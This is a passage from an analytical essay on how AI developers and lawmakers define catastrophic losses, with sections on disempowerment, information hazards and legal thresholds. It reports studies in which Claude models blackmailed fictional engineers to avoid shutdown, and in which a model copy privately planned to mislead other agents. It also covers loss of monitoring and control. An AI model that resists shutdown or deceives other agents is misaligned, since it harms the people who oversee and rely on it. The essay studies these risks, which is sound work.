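- Meta can trace a path to it and simulate at least one scenario along that path.
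- The harm would be devastating and large in scale.
- Nobody could bring it about with existing tools without general-purpose AI.
- The effects would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

The third condition closely matches the distinction between LLM-enabled and LLM-involved attacks. Meta leaves out the detailed steps of its scenarios while it works out how to balance openness with security.

The outcomes on the list are less specific than the method suggests. One is the spread of "known medium-impact biological or chemical weapons" to people with low or moderate skill. In STPA's terms, that is closer to a hazard than a loss, and it specifies no death toll. Several of the cybersecurity outcomes combine "large-scale casualties" with "significant financial loss", so a huge theft and a deadly power cut could fall under the same heading. For loss of control, Meta lists failures of control,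 such as losing the ability to monitor a model in operation, instead of the resulting harms, because it thinks many of those may be unforeseeable. These failures are hazards, but Meta can test for them, which suggests that a developer can sometimes do useful work without naming the final loss.

Amodei's essay is blunter, naming a biological attack with casualties "potentially in the millions or more". It also names mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary life, which in the worst case could crowd out all other life on Earth. Amodei thinks only an AI far more capable than those of January 2026 might help create it. He identifies the likely attacker and the model's role but declines to explain how anyone would make a biological weapon. In a footnote, he adds that the law should not force companies to disclose the technical steps they block.

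Amodei is less specific about AI systems that turn against people, writing that "we don't need a specific narrow story" to take the danger seriously. But elsewhere in the essay he says that much stronger government action should wait for better evidence and for a danger specific enough to write workable rules about. His proposals follow that pattern. For AI systems acting on their own, he wants to begin with laws that make companies disclose their safety practices. For bioweapons, he also starts with disclosure but thinks the time for a targeted law may be close. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings, but its remedies for biological attacks are specific because its warning about them is specific.

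### Losses missing from the list

A list of named losses may draw attention away from everything that isn't on it. For example, the Center for AI Policy, in *Meta's Frontier AI Framework*, criticised Meta's first policy for dealing only with misuse and ignoring what AI agents might do by themselves. Meta added a section on loss of control in April 2026. The problem is common, as most of the companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. Amodei, who concentrates on biology, accepts that a more dangerous route may emerge.

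The usual reply is to keep an open category beside the named losses, and Meta does something like this. It holds workshops with experts to look for new outcomes, says it will learn from incidents and near misses, and keeps a separate group of possible outcomes that need more research before joining the main list. It also admits that there may always be "unknown unknowns".

An open category such as "other severe harms" needs specific commitments attached to it, because the line alone would fail for the reasons already given. A company could promise two workshops a year with outside experts and name the person who must publish the results. Anyone could then check whether the workshops took place, even though nobody can test for an unknown loss. The entry conditions would still matter, because under Meta's rules a danger that nobody knows how to simulate could stay in the research group indefinitely.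 The method a superintelligence would use might well be such a danger.

### Vivid events and likelier ones

A massacre is easier to imagine than a long series of software errors, so it may get more attention than its probability deserves. Reports of past harm can have a similar bias. For *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) drew on more than 200 cases from the public AI Incident Database, and warns that the database overrepresents attention-grabbing events because it relies on journalists. Many of the recorded harms came from systems built for a single purpose, and the risk of harm has so far been only weakly related to a model's capability. Hoffmann also shows why general measures won't replace specific ones. Better security, for example, may reduce deliberate misuse, but it doesn't prevent the harm a system can cause where it is used, even when it works as intended.

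The best answer to this objection is to state a probability and a severity with each named loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an LLM-enabled pathogen release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in a given year and would kill 100,000 people, while errors in hospital software have a 90% chance of killing 200 people in the same year. The pathogen release then averages 100 deaths a year and the software errors average 180, so the less dramatic loss ranks first. If the chance of the pathogen release were 1 in 100 instead, its average would rise to 1,000 deaths and the order would reverse. Stating these figures doesn't settle which loss should rank first, but it lets people argue about the probability that the ranking depends on.

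Naming an event doesn't supply that probability. In *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes limits based on threat scenarios from limits on the likelihood or severity of an outcome. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out one way to connect them, using a practice from the nuclear industry. Experts estimate each part of a scenario for models of different ability, giving a best guess and a range, and follow a four-step procedure meant to reduce overconfidence. The ranges may be very wide for an attack that has never happened, but even a wide range is more useful than a vivid description alone, because readers can see from it how much the ranking could change.

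Amodei gives no such range. He calls the risk of a major biological attack serious, but says that nothing in the essay is meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood". He also says that people should probably worry substantially more about governments or companies using AI to seize power, but readers cannot check that ranking without probabilities.

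## The view that slow and present societal harms belong on the list

Two groups object to a list of only attacks and takeovers because it leaves out societal harm. One fears that people could permanently lose control of their societies without any disaster. The other wants governments and companies to deal first with harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and surveillance.

### Losing influence without a takeover

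The first group fears gradual disempowerment, a term taken from a 2025 paper by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives two reasons why governments and markets serve ordinary people. One is deliberate control, such as voting, boycotts and strikes. The other is that institutions need people. Kulveit and colleagues think this reason may matter more, though it is less visible. A government that neglects its citizens' health and schooling, for example, ends up with fewer capable workers, less tax revenue and a weaker army.

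AI could remove that need in stages:

1. Companies replace workers with AI systems, which they can copy at once and run day and night. A company that refuses loses business to those that don't.
2. Wages become a smaller part of the economy. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumers do about 70% of the spending. People who earn less have less say in what companies produce.
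3. Governments collect more tax from AI profits and less from wages, so they have less reason to educate people or listen to them.
4. AI systems take over the work of officials, police and soldiers. Strikes, protests and refusals to obey lose their force.
5. The companies and governments that gain from the change use their money and power to protect it.
6. Elections and courts may continue, but people can no longer change much through them.

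Each step could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, so Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems with their makers' intentions wouldn't prevent this loss.

In the milder version they describe, people may be richer than today but have no say in where the economy is heading. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities, which could end in extinction. Taxing AI profits and sharing out the money would help with poverty, but people would then depend on the state for income just when it had less reason to care about them.

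The best available evidence comes from rentier states, countries that live on oil instead of taxes. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, gives Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples and says that most citizens of such states live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where most citizens live fairly comfortably but can't vote out their rulers. Their situation is closer to the milder degree of disempowerment. Norway is a harder case for the theory, since it earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, probably in part because it was one before it found oil. Strong institutions can evidently survive for decades on oil money. But Norway still needs its workers, so it can't show what would happen in a country that needed hardly any.

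*Position* argues that governments should pass the tax before they lose the incentive to do so. That may be good advice about timing, but a government that came to depend on the tax would become a kind of rentier state.

### A small group in control

The fourth step could also let a few people seize power quickly. Kulveit and colleagues point out that rulers depend on security forces whose members can refuse orders. In August 1991, for example, a coup by Soviet hardliners collapsed within three days, partly because commanders would not storm the Russian parliament. If AI systems did the work of security forces, plotters would need far fewer people to cooperate.

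A coup is easier to list than the rest of gradual disempowerment because it has perpetrators and usually a date. A developer could write the loss as "a small group takes control of a country and nobody can remove it". The hazard might be "AI systems carry out unlawful orders that a soldier or official could have refused". Testers could then give a model such orders and see what it does. They would probably miss a government that legally extended its emergency powers every year, because no single order would look wrong.

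Kulveit and colleagues also worry about an outcome in which nobody holds power, unlike in a coup, where at least some people still do. Presidents and chief executives would have come to rely on AI systems for decisions they no longer understand.

### Slow damage that ends in a collapse

Gradual disempowerment could happen in a rich and orderly society, but slow harms could also end in society's collapse. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls this accumulative existential risk, in which many smaller harms from many AI systems weaken society until a shock it could once have survived destroys it for good. The paper distinguishes this from decisive existential risk, in which one superintelligent system causes an abrupt catastrophe.

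Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% of people control more than 70% of the world's wealth, and fake videos have made it hard to believe anything. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. People no longer trust the officials trying to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

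Meta's list already covers the kind of attack that acts as the trigger in this story. Kasirzadeh explains why the same attack might do far more damage in one year than in another. A company that listed only the attack would leave out the damage that made recovery impossible.

One objection is that people have recovered from earlier collapses of civilisation. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, and cites the speed at which COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast disruption can spread, but it is poor evidence of permanent collapse, because most economies were growing again within a year or two.

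Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms, and replies that this complexity is a reason to watch more closely. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. But Kasirzadeh leaves others to set the danger thresholds, and without them the monitors wouldn't know when to issue a warning.

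### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that both accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse. People notice what is happening to them, form movements and fight back, so Jedlička finds it implausible that a society would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. The expectation of very powerful AI might cause major conflict before anyone builds it. If so, the future would be less gradual than either account suggests, though not necessarily safer.

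Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance to be weak because each institution that people might use to resist is under the same pressure. For example, voters could ask the state to protect jobs, but AI companies would spend part of their growing profits on influencing the state.

Factory workers in the nineteenth century formed unions and won better pay, shorter hours and eventually the vote, which supports Jedlička. But they succeeded partly because the factories could not run without them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose that advantage. If they are right, resistance is much more likely to succeed while employers and armies still need people.

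*Memetic Capture* (2026) goes further and argues that people may never feel the loss of their culture. Culture shapes what people want, so a culture that AI had gradually changed would produce people who liked the result. This could happen, but the claim is very hard to test because both complaints about AI-made culture and contentment with it would count as evidence of the problem.

### Signs that would show it under way

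Sienicki and Sienicki set two conditions for permanent disempowerment: people have lost meaningful influence, and they have no realistic way to get it back. Statistics might show the first, but it is difficult to think of any that could show the second before it was too late.

Kulveit and colleagues propose several signs to watch. Each could mislead.

| Area | Proposed sign | How it could mislead |
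|---|---|---|
| Economy | AI's share of national income, separate from labour and capital | Owners of AI may still be ordinary savers with pensions |
| Economy | Share of major company decisions made mainly by AI | Managers may follow AI advice and record the decision as their own |
| Culture | Share of popular works made mainly by people | Authors may not admit to using AI |
| Government | Complexity of legislation | Laws were growing more complicated long before AI |

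Labour's share of income has the longest official record. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported a record low in *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The second step predicts such a decline, but this one began around 2000, long before chatbots, and economists have other explanations, such as foreign competition and the growing power of large companies. The Bureau's figure also covers only part of the economy, so it isn't directly comparable with the 60% that Kulveit and colleagues cite.

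Comparing occupations would be more informative. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) includes a dashboard, produced with the research arm of the payroll company ADP, that tracks employment by workers' age and by their occupation's exposure to AI. If AI is destroying jobs, employment should fall faster in the more exposed occupations. But even a clear result would only show that people had lost work, and a well-paid lawyer who loses a job to AI still has a vote and savings, at least for a while.

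Figures on how many people use AI are an even weaker sign of disempowerment. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, an online essay, observes that programmers who let AI write all their code haven't necessarily lost any power and may welcome the help. It suggests instead sending the people who supervise an AI system some decisions they ought to reject and counting how many they let through. Suppose a benefits office plants 100 wrong decisions among its files each year. If its staff catch 90 one year and only 40 five years later, they are probably checking less carefully. A commenter adds that staff may also stay silent about errors they notice, for fear of liability, so the test should record what happens after someone objects. This test comes closer to measuring influence than the other signs do, and an office could start using it now.

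Researchers have already measured disempowerment in individual users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for exchanges that might leave users with false beliefs, moral judgements that weren't really their own, or actions at odds with their values. Some users asked for the exact words to send to a romantic partner, then came back for the next message. A few later regretted sending these messages, and one wrote "it wasn't me".

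Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the people giving ratings may have changed over that year. Users also rated these cases above average, which is a problem for companies that train models to please users. Because the study measures a person's judgement in a single conversation, it can't show whether citizens as a whole still control their government, though Sharma and colleagues suspect that the effects of many such conversations could add up.

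### Harms that are already happening

The second group starts from people whom AI has already hurt. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of benefit fraud, using an algorithm that treated foreign nationality as a warning sign. Grey and Segerie mention that some American prisons use AI to monitor inmates' phone calls. The group also cites lost jobs, although it is hard to prove from the labour figures that AI was the cause.

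AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit based in Berlin and Zurich, argues for this view in a position paper by Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They say they take long-term risks seriously but object to how people reason about them. They argue that talk of an inevitable superintelligence presents a political choice as a fact of nature, so people discuss how to make it safe instead of whether anyone should build it.

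Loi and colleagues also reject the argument that, once future lives are counted, even a 1% chance of extinction outweighs any harm to people alive today. They object that the 1% is only somebody's opinion and that dignity and justice don't belong in such a calculation. Their doubts about the probability are reasonable. But the case for preventing extinction doesn't depend on counting future generations, since a 1% chance of killing everyone now alive amounts to about 80 million expected deaths.

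Their most pointed charge is that talk of extinction suits AI companies because it concerns "risks that don't threaten current business models or investor returns". The companies would lose their profits only if superintelligence escaped control, and by then profits would no longer matter. Meanwhile, a company can look responsible by funding research on distant dangers, without paying for the harm its products do now.

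This fairly describes a warning that requires no sacrifice from the company. It doesn't fit MIRI, whose proposed worldwide halt would ruin the leading AI companies. It is better to judge a company by what it would give up to prevent the loss it names. A danger may be real even if a company has a selfish reason to talk about it. Researchers can run experiments to test the related claim that talk of extinction distracts the public from present harms.

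### Suicide after long chatbot conversations

Some present harms are deaths. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI over their son's suicide, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him during months of conversation. OpenAI denies responsibility.

A user's death by suicide is at least as easy to name as a pathogen release. The hazard is that a model encourages a suicidal user, explains methods or discourages the user from seeking help. Trained staff could test for this by playing a suicidal person over hundreds of messages, since a few short questions might miss a danger that appears only in long conversations. So the testing argument for naming mass-casualty events applies here too.

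Attribution is harder because a person may talk to a chatbot before a suicide that would have happened anyway, so the distinction between LLM-involved and LLM-enabled attacks applies to suicides too. Sharma and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 800 million. At the worldwide suicide rate of about 9 per 100,000 people a year, roughly 70,000 people in a group that size would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect.

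If chatbots contributed to 1% as many deaths, that would be about 700 a year, more than most massacres cause. Nobody knows the true figure, and chatbots probably also persuade some people to get help. But a list restricted to mass-casualty events would exclude these deaths however many there were, because they happen one at a time.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both known for debunking exaggerated claims about AI, doubt catastrophe lists for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They accept that such technologies transform societies, but reject the picture of AI as "a separate species" that acts largely on its own.

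Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) say in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they have moved from writing about present-day effects to the medium term, so they no longer belong among those who put present harms first, though people often place them there. In July 2026, Narayanan added in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the normal technology framework holds unless there is a sharp break, for example if AI systems begin to improve themselves. Narayanan takes that possibility seriously but thinks no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work.

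*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), their latest statement, announces a new research organisation. It argues that how fast people and organisations can change will limit AI's effects more than the models' abilities will. It also argues that alignment is only one defence among many, and that the most neglected is resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb damage and recover.

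This is a good reason to expect job losses to come more slowly than the abilities of AI models suggest. A hospital may take years to adopt a new system because it has to train staff, satisfy regulators and work out who is liable. There is less reason to expect a delay in attacks, because someone planning a massacre doesn't have to meet these requirements and can use a new model on the day it comes out. Resilience is the better answer to attacks, since spare beds and a working backup generator help a hospital save lives whoever caused the emergency.

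### Common harms and rare ones

Present harms have an advantage over every other entry on the list because people can document them. Grey and Segerie count more than 1,000 cases in the AI Incident Database in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. Regulators can study those cases, change the rules and see whether the number falls.

Reducing present harms may do little to prevent rarer and larger losses. A safeguard that detects users in despair won't detect a calm user asking about pathogens, and an audit for hiring bias doesn't test for weapons risks. Society can also learn from a biased hiring tool, which it couldn't do after extinction. Grey and Segerie report that some researchers therefore want to work on unlikely disasters alongside present harms.

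Loi and colleagues reply that neglecting present harms can lead to disaster. They argue that rights violations weaken democracies, which then can't cooperate well enough to deal with existential threats. They consider this route to collapse about as plausible as one through misaligned AI, but admit that it needs more research. This comparison is a matter of opinion, like the probabilities they criticise.

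A more modest version of their reply is easier to defend. A regulator that investigates chatbot-related suicides needs the power to demand chat logs, staff who can read them and a company executive who has to answer questions. The same powers and staff would help after an LLM-enabled attack. But the regulator would also have to hire biosecurity specialists, and it would have no reason to do so unless someone had named such attacks, as well as suicides, as losses to prevent.

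## The view that harms should be stated in general terms

Some people who take LLM-enabled attacks seriously prefer the general term "catastrophic risk" in public documents. They worry that naming an attack gives attackers ideas, that detailed predictions turn out wrong, that a list leaves out unknown dangers, or that blunt wording drives away allies. More recently, researchers have also worried that AI models may learn bad behaviour from the warnings.

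### Drawing an attacker's attention

True information can help an attacker in several ways. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, distinguishes six, according to how the information spreads:

- A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a skilled person could develop without further help.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing out a powerful possibility, even one that is already public.
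- A template hazard comes from presenting a bad example that others may copy.
- A signalling hazard comes from what a statement reveals about the person who makes it.
- An evocation hazard comes from vivid description, which can stir up states of mind that dry prose would not.

The attention hazard is the main argument against naming attacks. An attacker has to work out which of countless ways to do harm are worth trying. Bostrom notes that if defenders talk mostly about viruses, an attacker may conclude that viruses are more promising than explosives. Naming an attack can therefore help an attacker even if the idea is already public. But Bostrom also warns that clumsy secrecy backfires. *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

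Al-Qaeda's files contain a real case of an attention hazard. On 15 April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, the group's deputy leader, wrote to its military chief, Muhammad Atef, about biological weapons. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* quotes the message, which came from a computer that a journalist bought in Kabul. Zawahiri wrote that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". He complained that Western officials kept worrying aloud that such weapons were easy to make. He may have been thinking of William Cohen, the American defence secretary, who held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television in 1997 and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's people.

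The message is good evidence that public warnings reach terrorists and can interest them, but weaker evidence that al-Qaeda would otherwise have overlooked these weapons. The group's committee on weapons of mass destruction dated from the early 1990s, and Osama bin Laden declared in 1998 that acquiring them was a religious duty. Former CIA director George Tenet traced the group's interest to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent, in the Tokyo subway. That attack would have drawn attention however officials worded their warnings.

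The programme began in May 1999 with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Its first scientist, a Pakistani microbiologist, failed to obtain a strain of anthrax that causes disease, and Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor, Yazid Sufaat, had only a bachelor's degree. Sufaat worked in a laboratory in Kandahar until the American-led invasion of October 2001 forced al-Qaeda to abandon it.

Accounts differ on how far the work had got by then. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, calls the project sophisticated, and the Deccan Herald reported that al-Qaeda had built a laboratory and acquired deadly strains. The Combating Terrorism Center, which gives a more detailed history, does not report that either scientist obtained such a strain. The programme never produced an attack.

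Al-Qaeda got the idea without effort but struggled to find expertise. In the same message, Zawahiri called looking for a specialist "the fastest, safest, and cheapest way" to proceed. A language model that could replace the specialist would make attention hazards more serious, because more of the people who noticed the possibility could act on it. Testing whether models give such help would also become more urgent, and developers can't design that test without naming the attack, at least among themselves.

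### A rule for what to publish

Biologists have long had to decide what to publish about dangerous research. In 2003 a group of journal editors, including those of *Nature* and *Science*, agreed that if an editor concludes that the potential harm of publishing a paper outweighs the potential benefit to society, the authors should modify it or the journal should not publish it.

The same rule can be applied to the five wordings of a single loss, from the vaguest to the most detailed.

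| Wording | What an attacker could learn | Benefit to others | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI could be harmful" | Nothing | Almost none | Publish |
| "Catastrophic risk" | Nothing | Shows that the harm is large | Publish |
| "An attack that kills many people" | Almost nothing | Shows that the danger includes human attackers | Publish |
| "A pathogen release by an untrained person helped by a language model, killing more than 1,000" | That other people think this is possible | Developers can derive a test, and outsiders can check it | Publish |
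| Operational instructions | How to carry out the attack | Some, for a few specialists | Withhold, or cut back to the wording above |

Only the fourth decision is open to much dispute. Cohen's warning was more specific than that wording because it gave the agent, the amount and the target. An official could have warned about a biological attack on a city without giving those details, and the public would have lost very little.

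The rule relies on an editor's judgement, and an editor may not know which piece of information an attacker lacks. Test results are a difficult case. For example, an attacker could have learned from Amazon's results to ask its model about radiological weapons, but Amazon had dealt with that weakness before publishing them. Software companies also often fix security flaws before they publish the details.

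The attention hazard of the fourth wording is now small, because governments discuss the danger openly. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union said they were especially concerned about AI risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology. Attackers will learn almost nothing new from one more company policy that mentions a pathogen release. Suddenly deleting such a sentence might even attract more interest, because, as Bostrom points out, clumsy attempts at secrecy can draw attention to what they are meant to hide.

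The argument is still strong for newly discovered weaknesses, rankings of which methods work best, and anything that explains how to carry out an attack. It also gives officials a reason not to dramatise a particular weapon on television.

### Detailed predictions that turn out wrong

In a 2021 online Q&A, someone asked the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano why so few people had written concrete accounts of how AI could lead to an existential catastrophe. His first guess was that "anything concrete is almost certainly wrong", which makes people doubt that such accounts are useful. He added that a story written in a reasonable amount of time will contain mistakes obvious to readers with the right background, who may use them to undermine the writer's whole position, and that writers find this demoralising.

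The point about probability is correct. If a story has ten details, and each has an 80% chance of being right when the earlier ones are, the whole story has only about an 11% chance of being right. With five details, the chance is about 33%. So a writer who wants to be right should leave details out.

But Christiano was explaining why there are few full stories, and he noted that threat models are somewhat broader than such stories. A named loss is broader still, and naming one doesn't mean predicting it. An architect can put a fire exit in a school without claiming to know where a fire will start, or that there will ever be one.

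Wrong details can still leave dangers untested, because people design tests around them. A company that worried only about untrained attackers might never check how much its model helps a trained biologist. This is a good reason to follow the *STPA Handbook* and record the loss separately from its causes. The company can then keep the loss as "more than 1,000 people die in a single event" and revise its list of likely attackers as it learns more.

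### Dangers nobody has thought of

Broad wording has a clearer advantage in law. A law that covered only pathogens and cyberattacks would not apply to a new kind of weapon, and legislators might need years to amend it. The European Union's broad definition of systemic risk avoids this problem.

When a law's list of harms ends with "and other severe harms", courts in English-speaking countries often read that phrase as covering only things similar to the items before it. A judge might therefore decide that a law listing weapons doesn't cover an AI system that escapes its developer's control. Drafters can reduce this risk by stating the general category first, then listing specific losses as examples and saying that the list is not complete. A regulator could then require tests for the named losses and still act on a new one.

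General wording allows a regulator to act on unforeseen dangers, but somebody still has to look for such dangers, for example through expert workshops like Meta's.

### Keeping a coalition together

People rarely defend vague wording in public as a way to keep allies, though some act as if they believe in it. The drafter of SB 1047 who thought a weaker bill might have become law came close to defending it. Researchers may also feel that writing "severe harm" is safer for their reputations than describing a massacre. Bostrom gives the example of academics who avoid a subject because it attracts cranks and they don't want to be mistaken for one.

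The online essay *Power vs Precision* suggests why large groups drift towards vague language. It compares them to people stacking rocks. A clumsy partner will knock over a delicate pile, so the careful partner learns to build a cruder one. In the essay's account, a group's strength is roughly the sum of its members' strength, but its precision is only a little better than that of its least precise member. The essay says "you have about five words" when the audience is large and varied.

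This seems true of slogans, but the essay presents losing precision as a drawback of working with others and doesn't recommend it. A short statement can also plainly name the catastrophe it aims to prevent. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement named extinction but gave no probability, and people with very different estimates signed it. A coalition could likewise name mass-casualty attacks and let its members disagree about how probable they are.

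The argument for moderation also doesn't require vague language. An attack that kills 1,000 people is a specific loss, and it sounds much less far-fetched than the end of humanity. A bill can demand less, as the SB 1047 drafter wanted, and still be clear enough to interpret.

Vague agreement may also not last. Suppose two groups sign a pledge to prevent "severe harm from AI", but one wants weapons testing and the other wants audits of hiring software. They can campaign together until a government offers to fund a single programme, and then they will discover that they meant different harms.

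### Warnings as training data

The text that language models learn from includes writing about AI. Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2025), raised the possibility in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* that texts about AI turning against people teach models to behave that way. Turner wanted developers to change how they train models, and did not ask pessimists to stop sharing their opinions.

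To test the idea, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four versions of a small model from scratch. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one version and well for the other. Each version then answered thousands of questions about what an AI assistant should do in a given situation, choosing between an aligned and a misaligned option. Some questions matched situations in the synthetic documents, and others came from a textbook that had been kept out of those documents.

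| Training text | Misaligned choices, matching questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary discussion of AI seemed to make the models worse. But adding more than five billion tokens (words or parts of words) of bad examples raised the rate of misaligned choices by only six percentage points on matching questions, and had no effect on other questions. Good examples had a far larger effect. After the further training that turns a raw model into a chatbot, the version with the bad examples made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary version. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct later. Their models were far weaker than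 the leading models, and they trained each version only once.

The effect looks even weaker in a larger model. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described an experiment that trained a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, on some of the same documents. The good and bad documents had the expected effects on the original questions, but the differences were smaller. In more realistic chat tests, the model that had read bad documents did about as well as the one that had read good ones, and both did at least as well as a model that had read neither. When the models acted as agents, they did not differ significantly on average. The experiment included no safety training, so safety training can't have hidden a difference.

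Anthropic's researchers give pretraining text a larger role. In earlier tests, the company's Claude models sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to gaps in safety training, which left the model to fall back on expectations about AI that it had most likely learned from science fiction. Training on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In another experiment, training on conversations in which Claude advised people about ethical dilemmas cut the average misconduct rate across three tests from 22% to about 1%. These results show that developers can correct the behaviour, but not how much of it came from fiction, because nobody trained a version of Claude without the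 fiction.

The AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that writing about misalignment can make models misaligned only if the texts are very prominent and the models get little later training. It calls anything the group writes "a drop in the ocean". The group has an interest in this conclusion because it publishes detailed stories about AI catastrophe. But billions of tokens of bad examples had only a small effect, which supports the conclusion.

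All these experiments used texts about AI systems that misbehave, so they are weak evidence about the effects of texts on human attackers. In a more relevant experiment, reported in *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) gave copies of an existing model additional training on documents about the same 1,625 uses of chatbots, but varied the users' motives between copies. Copies trained on documents in which most users exploit other people judged 78% of harmless requests to be ill-intentioned, compared with at most 2% for the other copies. Beliefs about users shifted even when the hostile documents made up only 1% of the training text.

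The suspicious copies also behaved worse. Kumar and colleagues placed one among four ordinary agents that shared a limited resource. In all 15 trials, the suspicious copy privately planned to mislead the others, and the group used up the resource.

Unlike those documents, a safety policy that names a mass-casualty attack concerns a tiny number of users, and its writers can say how rare such users are. Companies that publish reports on misuse have more reason to take care, since readers who see many cases and no figures for ordinary use could conclude that most users are criminals.

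Stories about people can influence a chatbot too. For *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about human characters. In 100 of the stories, a helpful adviser gave subtly harmful advice after an insult. The chatbot then did the same in 16% of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. In other experiments, chatbots picked up habits more readily from helpful characters than from dismissive ones.

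A story about a lone killer would therefore probably have less influence than one about a friendly expert who supplies the missing step. "Helped by a language model" describes something like that expert, so this research is a weak reason to be careful with the fourth wording. A safety policy can address this by saying, right after it names the loss, that the model must refuse to help. The policy would then resemble the good examples in the experiment by Tice and colleagues, many of which showed an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it.

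Both studies of human characters further trained finished models on small, concentrated sets of text, which probably has more effect than scattering the same text through the billions of pages used in initial training. Those pages already include years of government statements and news reports about AI and weapons. Developers also choose their training data, so if warnings about attacks affected models' behaviour, developers could filter out the warnings or add better examples, and nobody would have to make public warnings vague.

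## Whether a mass-casualty loss can be defined precisely enough to use

A legislature or company that wants to name mass-casualty attacks as a loss has to decide the minimum number of casualties, which kinds of attack count, and how much the AI must have contributed. Two American states, the European Union and several AI companies have made these decisions. Their definitions differ even on fairly simple cases, more because of the conditions attached to the casualty number than because of the number itself.

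### Definitions at the end of 2026

California's SB 53 requires companies that train the largest AI models to report serious incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk". The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold for that risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

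New York's RAISE Act originally had a different definition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed an amendment, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), that replaced the definition with California's almost word for word.

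OpenAI uses two definitions. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which governs when the company holds back a model or stops developing it, defines "severe harm" as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with California's law and the European code of practice, sets its threshold at more than 50 deaths.

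The European code, which companies can follow to show they comply with the EU's AI Act, gives no number. It lists four risks and also requires companies to look for others that could seriously affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

| Definition | People harmed | Money lost | Kinds of event | Changes in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured in one incident | More than $1 billion | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; crimes and cyberattacks by unsupervised AI; AI evading control | Took effect on 1 January |
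| RAISE Act | Same | Same | Same | Amended in March, with effect from 1 January 2027 |
| European code | No number | No number | CBRN, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and others that companies identify | Under the AI Act, enforcement could begin in August |
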